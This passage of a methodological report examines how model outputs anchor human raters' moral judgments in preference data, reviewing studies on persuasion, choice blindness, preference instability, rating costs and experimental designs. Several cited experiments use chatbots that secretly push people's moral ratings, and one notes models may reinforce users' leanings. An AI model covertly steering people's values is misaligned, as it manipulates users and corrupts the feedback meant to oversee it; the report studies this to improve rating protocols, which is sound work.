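Two other research groups tested whether such changes persist. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed four events with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their rating and four with a neutral one. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the events discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

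The chatbot argued for leniency after high ratings and for strictness after low ones. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, so part of the change might have happened without persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which again suggests that people can't easily tell when a model has influenced them.

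In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two randomly assigned chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. People moved toward the principles of their chatbot. Two weeks later, the gap between the groups had narrowed from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for rule-based thinking and from 0.98 to 0.73 for consequence-based thinking, but it was still substantial.

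The researchers take this persistence as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. It does make momentary agreement an unlikely explanation, but a bad argument can also have a lasting effect, and people may remember their last answer and repeat it. So a lasting change may or may not reflect learning, though one that disappears by the next day probably doesn't.

#### The missing experiment

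No published experiment appears to have randomized whether people record their own view on a moral question before or after comparing answers to it. Yan's trial with trainee teachers tested both orders, but experts had agreed on the answers to its scenarios. The closest studies on moral questions collected an initial judgment from every participant, so their results can't be used to compare the two orders.

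| Study | First judgment | What people saw next | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues | Earlier in the same session | A written argument against their view | 32% and 37% reversed | None |
| Teng, Zhong and colleagues | Just before the conversation | A persuasive chatbot | Ratings moved its way and stayed there | A neutral chatbot |
| Lyu, Kim and colleagues | A week earlier | A chatbot with fixed moral principles | People moved toward its principles | A chatbot with opposing principles |
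| Park and colleagues | Just before the prompt | A prompt to reconfirm if a model disagreed | Ratings changed in 6.9% of prompted cases | None |

The last row comes from a working annotation project, *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which paid online workers to rate how morally acceptable an action was in a pictured situation. If a model's rating differed from the worker's by at least one point out of five, the software asked the worker to reconfirm their rating. It did so for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and workers changed their ratings in 366 of those.

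The figure is far below the roughly one third who reversed in the Japanese trial. A request to check an answer is much weaker than a page of arguments, and the workers were rating everyday actions, many of which were probably easier to judge than the trolley problem. Park and colleagues show that a large project can collect moral judgments before a model intervenes. They didn't test what the workers would have said if the model's judgment had come first.

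The missing experiment could show that raters who judge first choose truthful answers more often than raters who see the candidate answers first, but it couldn't show which group chose better.

### Telling learning from anchoring

Suppose two raters, Ines and Paul, both write "Tell her the truth the first time she asks". Candidate A recommends deflection and mentions that the mother may hear of the death as if for the first time every evening. Both raters switch to deflection. When they are asked what made them keep or change their advice, Ines writes, "I hadn't thought about her grieving from the beginning each time," and Paul writes, "On reflection, this just seems better."

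Ines has named a consideration that others can assess. If she listed her key considerations before the reveal, the team can also check whether this one was new to her. If it was already on her list, she had considered it and still chosen the truth, so it doesn't explain the change.

Paul gave no reason that the team could assess. He may have followed A because it was fluent, or he may have responded to the same reason as Ines without being able to put it into words. He might also have answered differently on a second try anyway. The team should record that he gave no reason for the change rather than conclude that the model misled him.

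Ines's explanation also doesn't prove what changed her mind. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The workers failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Many then praised the answer they had rejected, and these explanations were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. One worker had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The worker was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and described it as specific and accurate.

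If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, Ines may have changed her mind for another reason and found this one afterwards. Her explanation is best treated as a claim that the team can test. One way is to ask a follow-up question in which the reason no longer applies:

> Suppose the mother would remember the news the next day and wouldn't ask again. What would you advise?

If repeated grief really persuaded Ines, she should now return to telling the truth. If she still recommends deflection, her view probably rests on something else. Paul can answer the same question, and if he also returns to telling the truth, he may have understood the reason better than he explained it. The question hints at what the team is looking for, so it works best as one of several variations, including some that shouldn't affect the answer, such as changing the mother to an aunt.

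#### Testing the reason on other raters

A team can also extend the design that Krügel and colleagues used to test whether the reason persuades people without the rest of the candidate. The team would randomly assign new raters to see nothing, a bare recommendation to deflect, the point about repeated grief without a recommendation, or both. The table uses invented results.

| What raters read before judging | Share recommending the truth | Difference from reading nothing |
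|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | – |
| "I would gently change the subject" | 50% | −5 points |
| "She may hear it as fresh news every evening" | 38% | −17 points |
| Both sentences | 35% | −20 points |

Here, the consideration alone produces most of the shift, which suggests raters are responding to its content. If the bare recommendation had lowered the share by 18 points and the consideration by 3, anchoring would be the better explanation. The result describes the group, so it can't show which of the two influences changed Paul's judgment.

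A real reason can also mislead raters if it is the only one they hear. Candidate A mentions repeated grief but not that the mother may sense an evasion and become more anxious. The team could show the second point to raters who had switched. If many went back to favoring telling her the truth, their switch had depended on which side's reasons the model happened to mention.

None of these tests has an established record with preference comparisons. They also take too much work to run on every message, so a team would use them on a sample of questions where many raters change their verdict.

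### Whether a first judgment records a view or creates one

The argument so far assumes that raters have a view before they see the model outputs. An important objection is that many don't, and that some will invent one even when they could choose "I don't know". The protocol might then lead them to keep that invented view despite a good argument against it.

Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. They describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, and non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a preference. They looked for signs of both in two public datasets where people had rated similar items more than once on a 100-point scale.

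In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the same person's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 pairs. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the message, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like mistakes in the task, and only one seemed to be a real preference that hadn't settled. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

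The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Sorting them into categories also took judgment. Still, all the inconsistencies about routine content were non-attitudes, while most of those about value-laden content were constructed preferences. A team therefore gains nothing by asking for a first judgment on a greeting, and when it asks for one on a moral question, it will often get a view the rater has only just formed.

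Wu makes the stronger claim that the preferences used to train chatbots depend on how researchers elicit them. Besides the swapped choices, Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's choices of faces, and people carried the false preference into later choices. In others, reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. If falsely believing that you chose something can make you prefer it, writing down a verdict might also make you prefer that verdict.

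The swaps are weaker evidence that people had no preference to begin with. The workers were reading unfamiliar text and saw only one answer on the explanation page, so they may have forgotten the other or trusted the software. About 40% showed some sign of noticing the swap, such as describing it in a later questionnaire. People also notice more swaps when the subject is their own moral attitudes, for which Wu cites detection rates of 33% to 50%.

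The objection also applies to the usual order, where raters without a view form one while reading the model's answers. They will form a view in either order, but the order affects what influences it. Asking for their judgment first at least lets them begin with the user's situation and their own experience. Wu's own recommendations include having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice, which resembles asking for considerations first.

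#### Asking for the first judgment twice

A team can check how settled a first judgment is by asking for it again before showing any candidates. Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, people almost never changed theirs. On controversial choices, about 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from their usual one.

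Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability, averaging 6% to 20% depending on the choice, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers were less stable when choices involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about each patient, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but not those caused by tiredness or inattention.

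The repeated judgment gives a team a baseline for the switch rate. In an invented example, 200 raters answer the dementia question twice, three days apart, and 160 give the same verdict both times while 40 change theirs. The team then shows the candidates to a random half of each group and asks everyone again.

| First two verdicts | Changed on the third, without candidates | Changed on the third, with candidates | Difference |
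|---|---|---|---|
| Same (160 raters) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 15 points |
| Different (40 raters) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 points |
| All (200 raters) | 13 of 100 (13%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 13 points |

Without the baseline, the team would report that 26% of raters switched after seeing the candidates, although half as many switch without seeing them. Almost all the switches that the candidates caused are among raters with stable views. The other raters change their answers so often that their switches are weak evidence about the model.

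Stable answers still don't prove that raters held the view before the team asked, because they may remember what they wrote and repeat it. The kidney studies made remembering harder by mixing the repeated choices with dozens of others and changing their layout, but a question about someone's dead father is easy to remember. The team could reword the question or change details that shouldn't matter. It could also compare the second answers with those of new raters answering for the first time. If the returning raters are much surer than the new ones and choose "I don't know" less often, the first request probably helped to create their view.

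Open-ended tasks need a looser standard for what counts as a changed judgment. A rater evaluating wedding toasts might first imagine a funny one and then prefer a touching one. This isn't a reversal, because both can be good and the rater never rejected touching toasts. For such tasks, a list of what the response should do is more useful than a verdict, and the team should count a change only when the rater gives up something on that list.

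### When independence matters

How much this matters depends on why the team is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Evidence can concern a fact or what a community believes, and the two kinds need different protocols. The table applies these roles to the dementia question.

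| Role | Question for the rater | Judgment to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | "Which answer best fits our policy on honesty?" | Whichever agrees with the designers more often |
| Evidence about a fact | "Does hearing of the death again usually cause fresh distress?" | The final one, with first judgments kept as independent evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | "What would you advise this person to do?" | The first one |
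| Authority | "As a representative of the public, what should the chatbot advise?" | The final one, after hearing several sides |

When raters apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, even answers to moral questions can be marked right or wrong, because the designers can say what they would have chosen. If company policy forbids advising a lie and a rater accepts such advice because the response is charming, the rater has made a mistake. The team can calculate whether judging first prevents more of these mistakes than it causes. Raters don't need to be independent of the designers, so the team can train them on worked examples. Coyne places OpenAI's early work on following instructions in this category, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favored raters who agreed with them.

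For a factual question, independent judgments are stronger evidence when combined, but it also helps when raters learn. A nurse who changes an answer after reading a correct explanation has become a better source, so the team should keep the final judgment too.

Independence matters most when the team wants to know what a community thinks. Raters then work like people answering a poll, and a pollster wouldn't give everyone the same essay to read first. Even if Ines changed her judgment because she learned something from candidate A, she no longer represents people who haven't read it. Her first judgment reflects what the community thinks now, while her final one suggests how it might respond to candidate A's argument.

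Relying on final judgments could also create a feedback loop. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley problems became more utilitarian from one version to the next, putting more weight on total consequences. It suggests a model may adopt its users' moral leanings and reinforce them through its advice. If raters move toward a model's view and the next model learns from their ratings, the developer may mistake the first model's leaning for public opinion. The developer can check for this by comparing final judgments with first judgments, at least for raters whom earlier model answers haven't already influenced.

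The most difficult case is when raters' judgments are supposed to carry authority. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature, whose decisions count because its members represent the public. Choosing members who agree with the designers, or overruling those who don't, would take away the independence that gives them authority. For the same reason, the developer's own model shouldn't provide all the arguments they hear. But legislators are supposed to listen and change their minds, so a rule against revising their first judgments would defeat the purpose. Ines's final vote should count in full if she has also read a serious case for telling the truth. Paul's should also count in full, even though he hasn't explained it, because representatives don't have to explain their votes.

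Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne notes that raters asked to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" aren't told whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Raters will guess differently, and the team may mistake those differences for moral disagreement. Asking for a first judgment won't fix this, because raters will be just as unsure of their role when they make it. The team has to choose the role before it writes the prompt.

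## Budgeting for time, money and fatigue

The time and money a rater-first protocol requires depend mostly on how much raters write before they see the model outputs. The writing may also tire raters and make their later judgments worse, an effect that is harder to estimate.

### How long a first judgment takes

In the radiology trial, judging first took hardly any extra time. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds in the two-step workflow and 139 in the one-step workflow, and the averages were 189 and 191. The researchers had expected a much bigger gap. But the fastest radiologist took about one minute per X-ray and the slowest took over six, so a trial with 19 people could easily have missed a difference of half a minute.

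Those medians don't apply to written answers. Both groups of radiologists filled in the same form with 33 findings, so those who judged first had the same amount to record and just recorded it earlier. Many of them then spent very little time on the AI's output. Writing a reply about the mother with dementia is work that an ordinary comparison doesn't involve.

Even when nobody writes anything, the extra time can be much larger than it was for the radiologists. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scoring sleep recordings took almost twice as long when they used the AI afterwards to check their work as when it helped from the start, because they had to go through all the data again.

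Two other projects timed tasks closer to those in a rater-first protocol. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from OpenAI, reports how long labelers took to read a passage from a book and then either write a short summary or compare two summaries. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), the queries were deliberately difficult, and annotators compared long answers to them. Some also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

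| Task | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two long answers | 7 minutes | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Comparing them and marking passages | 7.6 minutes | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Reading a passage and comparing two summaries | 2.5 + 1.5 minutes | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |
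| Reading a passage and writing a summary | 2.5 + 4 minutes | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |

The summaries were limited to roughly 100 words, about the length of the full answers suggested earlier, so four minutes is a reasonable lower estimate for writing a full answer. It is a lower estimate because someone giving advice has to decide what to say, whereas a summarizer already has the content on the page.

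Nobody seems to have timed raters listing considerations for each message. Marking passages added only 36 seconds, but those annotators had already read both answers closely and had text in front of them to mark. Participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for each request, so a team that allows two minutes can probably expect a short list.

Raters get faster. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the average time per text fell about 11%, from 6.56 minutes to 5.86, when annotators repeated a set of texts. A pilot with new raters will therefore somewhat overstate the time needed.

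### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants 10,000 comparisons, each takes 3 minutes, and raters earn $30 an hour. The extra cost of a first judgment is:

extra cost = comparisons × share with a first judgment × extra minutes ÷ 60 × hourly pay

The times in the table are assumptions too. The last column shows how many comparisons the team could afford if its budget stayed at $15,000.

| Before the reveal | Extra time | Share of comparisons | Extra cost | Total | Comparisons for $15,000 |
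|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | $15,000 | 10,000 |
| Verdict | 30 seconds | All | $2,500 | $17,500 | About 8,600 |
| Considerations | 2 minutes | All | $10,000 | $25,000 | 6,000 |
| Full answer | 15 minutes | All | $75,000 | $90,000 | About 1,700 |
| Full answer | 15 minutes | 5% | $3,750 | $18,750 | 8,000 |

The assumptions about time per item and hourly pay are plausible. The annotator guidelines in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) give 2 to 5 minutes as the typical time per item. Annotators who wrote explanations for *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) earned £22.59 an hour, or about $30.

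Simpler work can cost far less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers paid £9 an hour (about $12) labeled TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each. At that hourly wage, every dollar figure in the budget would fall by 60%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a preference label, compared with $1.50 in the example, but left out the cost of training annotators and hiring experts.

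The estimate of 15 minutes per answer is the most doubtful figure. If raters could write a usable answer in four minutes, as OpenAI's labelers did with summaries, asking for one every time would add $20,000 instead of $75,000. But an answer that needs research could easily take longer than 15 minutes.

The cheap options also have costs that are easy to forget. If raters need another 30 seconds after the reveal to give a new verdict and confidence rating, that adds $2,500. Sorting both verdicts into categories, at 15 seconds each, adds another $2,500. If 20% of raters switch, and a second rater spends 4 minutes on the whole procedure for each switch, that adds another $4,000. The 30-second verdict then costs $11,500 rather than $2,500. The team can skip some of these steps, but it will learn much less from the verdicts.

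### Fatigue, dropout and dislike

No published study appears to have followed raters for days or weeks as they wrote a first judgment for every item. The nearest evidence, from simpler labeling work and from surveys with open-ended questions, is mixed.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly in batches of 500. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they were paying less attention to each tweet.

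Fatigue may not fully explain the drop in agreement. The students sped up early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, which spread the work over more days. With only three students, Abdulmumin and colleagues can't separate tiredness from scheduling, but a team could reasonably avoid spreading a batch over weeks.

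In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found much steadier work among thousands of Mechanical Turk workers. Workers who completed at least 100 image-description tasks began with 97.9% of their descriptions correct and ended with 96.6%. Their descriptions became slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4%. Unlike the students, these workers could stop whenever they liked, and the analysis left out anyone who stopped before 100 tasks. In a separate experiment, weaker workers often quit when the standard for accepting work was high.

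Repetition matters more for first judgments than for image descriptions. A rater who writes "acknowledge the feeling, then change the subject" for every family problem may be giving sensible advice, but the team learns little from the repeated answers. The team could track the share of distinct word pairs in each rater's answers, as Hata and colleagues did, and read a sample when it drops. They also found that a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average, so a short paid trial may be enough to choose raters.

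Two smaller pieces of evidence on fatigue also conflict. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowdworkers who judged online profiles sped up during a session and tended to become less accurate. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), annotators' use of shortcuts was almost uncorrelated with how many items they had already completed.

#### What surveys show about written answers

People skip questions that require writing far more often than questions with a list of options. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates than others?* examined 92 open-ended questions from the center's online surveys and found that people skipped them about 18% of the time on average, compared with 1% to 2% for questions with fixed options.

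Skip rates depended most on how hard people had to think. The typical rate was three times as high for the most demanding questions as for the easiest. Only 3% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic declined to name their choice for the 2020 presidential nomination, whereas 52% of people skipped a question about further measures to reduce racial inequality. Naming a candidate is rather like giving a verdict, while suggesting measures is more like listing considerations. Paid raters are less likely to leave a box empty, but they may give a perfunctory answer such as "be kind".

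Answers also seem to get worse toward the end of a questionnaire. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) report that in the web survey described in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, people skipped more of the questions near the end and gave shorter written answers. But Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, found little difference in data quality between a 50-minute questionnaire and a 35-minute one. Both were long, so that experiment can't show whether a much shorter session would have helped.

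A long task may put people off before they begin. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 75% of people started a survey described as taking 10 minutes, and 62% started one described as taking 30. The people who stay may not be typical. Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann found, across 29 web surveys, that more educated and more motivated people gave better written answers. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* shows that whether people skip these questions depends partly on their demographic group. If the team wants to know what a community thinks, a demanding protocol could therefore record people's views more clearly but make the sample less representative.

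Letting raters speak instead of type might reduce the strain. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* notes that people give shorter answers to follow-up questions, and skip them more often, when they have to type than when they answer an interviewer. But an interviewer also encourages people to keep talking, so dictation software may not have the same effect.

#### Whether people dislike the designs that help them

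Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. If that held for paid raters, a team could expect complaints or resignations. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Participants who did better when the AI gave wrong advice about a meal also trusted it less and were less keen to use the system, but people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to like it less, whichever design they use.

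On a five-point scale of whether people would like to use the system often, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the designs that showed advice immediately averaged 3.78, which was not a significant difference. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult.

The radiologists who judged first took about as long as those who saw the AI's output immediately, but they gave the AI a lower score for making them faster (2.5 compared with 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Raters may therefore feel that judging first slows them down even when it doesn't, so a team should ask them whether it feels slower as well as timing them.

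### Asking for fewer first judgments

A team can cut the cost most by asking less often. The table shows three ways to do this for the 15-minute answer, assuming that raters disagree about 15% of comparisons and that the 10,000 comparisons cover 2,000 messages, with five raters per message.

| Who writes an answer | Answers | Extra cost | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, on a random 5% of comparisons | 500 | $3,750 | Any record for the other 95% |
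| New raters, on contested comparisons only | 1,500 with one per comparison, or 3,000 with two | $11,250 or $22,500 | Cases where the candidates pulled everyone the same way |
| Separate writers, once per message | 2,000 | $15,000 | The raters' own first judgments |

The budget is higher for contested comparisons because it covers two written answers for each one. These let the team see whether people who haven't read the model outputs also disagree.

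A random sample is the safest choice for estimating how often raters switch. With 500 first judgments and a switch rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points if the judgments are independent. It rises to about 11 points for a topic with only 50 first judgments. The software should choose the sample, because raters would probably choose the easy messages.

Asking raters for their own judgment only on contested comparisons focuses effort where they disagree, but anchoring can also make raters agree, as it did with Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. If every rater sees two deflections and settles on the warmer one, the comparison won't look contested. The team should therefore also include a random sample of the comparisons on which raters agreed.

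Separate writers suit a team that mainly wants human-written candidates. Each answer they write can be shown to all five raters, who may tire less because they don't have to write anything. But the team can't tell how much the candidates changed those raters' judgments, because it didn't record what the raters thought before they saw the candidates.

Surveys use a related method called a matrix design, in which each person gets a random subset of the questions. A rating team could similarly have some raters write verdicts while others list considerations. Hanson and colleagues point out that a matrix design makes it harder to study how answers to different questions relate. In this case, the team couldn't check whether raters' verdicts followed from their own considerations.

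A rater's first judgment can also cover several comparisons of answers to the same message. OpenAI's labelers usually compared three pairs of summaries after reading a passage once, which cut the time per comparison from 4 minutes to about 1.8. Using one first judgment for three comparisons would likewise add only a third as much time to each. However, the rater has already seen model output by the second comparison, and the three results are less independent than results from three different messages.

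Asking once per session takes even less time. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators who first drew on their own experience took a median of 51.4 minutes per session, compared with 43.8 for the others. The time per item didn't rise, so the extra time was fixed per session, and longer sessions would spread it over more items. The exercise changed people's labels and made them more varied, but researchers can't use it to learn what a rater thought about a particular message before seeing the candidates.

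### Cheaper substitutes

Giving raters more time doesn't require them to write anything. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class while showing them an AI's prediction. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. In some cases, the researchers deliberately reversed a correct prediction. Workers rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25.

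A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another got the same times and saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two more groups got the same average time, one as a constant 18 seconds and the other as a random mix of short and long times. The table shows accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

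| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 36.4% |
| Random time | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI's confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 43.8% |

Extra time by itself made almost no difference. Adding the confidence label helped, but it recovered less than a third of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't test whether the label would have worked without the extra time. Overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in all four groups with AI.

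In the example budget, 15 extra seconds per comparison would cost $1,250. A 30-second wait would cost $2,500, the same as having raters write a verdict, but would leave the team with no record of what the rater thought. The wait is therefore poor value unless raters strongly object to writing.

Another substitute is a calibration set, a few chosen items that raters label before the main batch. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,640 annotators, who scored the sentiment of reviews from 1 to 5. Annotators gave lower scores after starting with very positive reviews and higher scores after starting with very negative ones.

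The researchers trained a model to find which opening reviews led to smaller errors, then used it to choose three. The first was neither very positive nor very negative, the second was very negative, and the third was close to neutral. Annotators then scored 15 food reviews. Their average error, excluding the unavoidable error from rounding to whole numbers, was 0.47 with the chosen set, 0.54 with three random reviews and 0.58 with none. The same selection rules reduced the error for hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

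Three extra items per batch of 15 would add $3,000 to the example budget. With batches of 100, the increase would be only $450, but the benefit might be smaller because annotators without calibration also improved as they saw more reviews.

Calibration addresses a different kind of anchoring, though, because the anchors in these experiments were earlier reviews in the batch, not model answers to the question at hand. A calibration set might stop a rater from judging a mediocre answer generously after a run of terrible ones, but the team still wouldn't know whether that rater would have told the mother the truth. Toker and colleagues also measured error as distance from the average score given by many people. On a moral question, reducing that distance could remove the disagreement the team wanted to record.

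## Testing whether the protocol reduced anchoring

Comparing ratings from before and after the protocol was introduced is a poor way to test whether first judgments change the final ratings, because the models, messages and raters will have changed too. Comparing raters who volunteer for the protocol with those who don't is also a poor test, because the two groups may already differ in how much they trust AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people with a more favorable view of AI let more of its errors through. If mostly skeptical raters volunteered, the protocol would therefore look effective even if it did nothing.

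### Running the test in a live project

Random assignment avoids both problems, and a team can do it within its normal workflow:

1. Before collecting any data, write down the main measure, the sample size and the rules for excluding raters.
2. Choose messages that have two defensible answers, and prepare a pair of candidates for each answer. For the question about the mother with dementia, both candidates in one pair recommend telling the truth, and both in the other recommend deflection.
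3. Randomly assign each rater to one of three groups. The rater-first group records a verdict, sees a pair of candidates, then chooses one and gives a new verdict. The model-first group sees the candidates immediately, then makes the same choice and gives a verdict. The no-candidates group gives only a verdict.
4. Whenever a rater in the rater-first or model-first group opens a message, have the software pick one of the two pairs at random.
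5. In the analysis, keep every rater in their original group, including those who skipped the first judgment.

All three groups should see the same wording of the verdict question. The no-candidates group shows what verdicts raters give when they never see the model's answers. The rater-first group's first judgments should resemble those verdicts. If they don't, raters in that group may have learned from earlier reveals what the model tends to say.

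Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, planned a similar check. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, 28 days apart. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The researchers compared the accuracy of these first diagnoses with the students' accuracy in the session without AI, to see whether the procedure itself affected performance.

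This crossover design compares each rater with themselves, so it needs fewer raters. But a rater who has spent weeks writing verdicts may keep forming them silently after switching to the model-first order. Baltay and colleagues found no significant carryover of this kind, but 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session. Keeping each rater in one group is simpler for a live project. The team should still report how many raters quit each group, because if the extra writing makes the least patient raters quit, those who remain may be more careful than the raters in the model-first group.

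### Separating following from agreeing

If 65% of raters would recommend deflection anyway, a model that always recommends deflection will match 65% of their verdicts without influencing anyone, so the agreement rate can be a misleading measure of influence. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that people agreed most with decision aids that resembled human judgment, both before and after seeing the advice, but that their agreement changed most with the aids that resembled it least.

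Choosing the candidates' stance at random solves this problem, as the coin flips did in the Anthropic trial. A rater's own view, whatever it is, will match a random stance half the time on average, so agreement will be about 50% if the candidates have no influence. The table uses invented results for messages on which half of the no-candidates group recommend the truth.

| Group | Recommend the truth after reading truthful candidates | Recommend the truth after reading deflecting candidates | Effect of the stance | Agreement with the candidates |
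|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-first | 71% | 29% | 42 points | 71% |
| Rater-first | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 65% |

The protocol reduced the candidates' influence from 42 points to 30. The agreement rates differ by only 6 points because a rater who ignores the candidates still agrees with them half the time.

#### Varying the stance without planting bad answers

A team could also measure influence with questions on which either stance is acceptable. This is better than showing raters false answers, which might mislead them and would spoil the ratings. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used such questions in an experiment on financial advice. Both options were appropriate, so the AI's advice was correct even when the participant's first choice had also been good.

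The same model should write both pairs, making the best honest case for each stance at a similar length. Someone should check all four candidates for factual errors before the test. The team should mark the ratings as test data so that nobody later mistakes them for ratings of the model's usual answers.

For a question with only one right answer, where this approach doesn't work, a team can compare two equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, did this with two programs that analyze grammar, Turbo and RBG. For each of 360 sentences, they randomly assigned one trained student to label the sentence from scratch, another to review those labels, and two others to correct the output of one program each. They then scored both programs against each set of labels, using the share of words for which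 a program found the right grammatical link and named it correctly.

| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The programs scored equally well against the independent labels, but each scored higher against labels that students had made by correcting its own output. Since the outputs were assigned to students at random, the students must have been following the programs to some extent.

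The table also shows why a test needs the no-candidates group. Each program scored higher on labels corrected from its rival's output than on labels written from scratch, so the students had also picked up tendencies that the two programs shared. Comparing only the two corrected sets would have missed this. Similarly, if the truthful and deflecting candidates all treat the mother's distress as the main concern, randomizing their stance won't reveal the effect of that shared emphasis on raters.

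When labels for a sentence differed, Berzak and colleagues also asked a student who hadn't worked on that sentence to rank them without knowing their source. The students preferred the from-scratch labels in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the program and the kind of label. A team without an answer key could have judges rank labels blind in the same way, though on a moral question the judges would bring their own views.

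### What each measure misses

The table shows four measures applied to the invented results. The last measure compares only raters who saw the same pair, under the assumption that raters judge independently.

| Measure | Model-first | Rater-first | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the candidates' stance | 71% | 65% | Why raters followed the candidates, and any influence that both pairs share |
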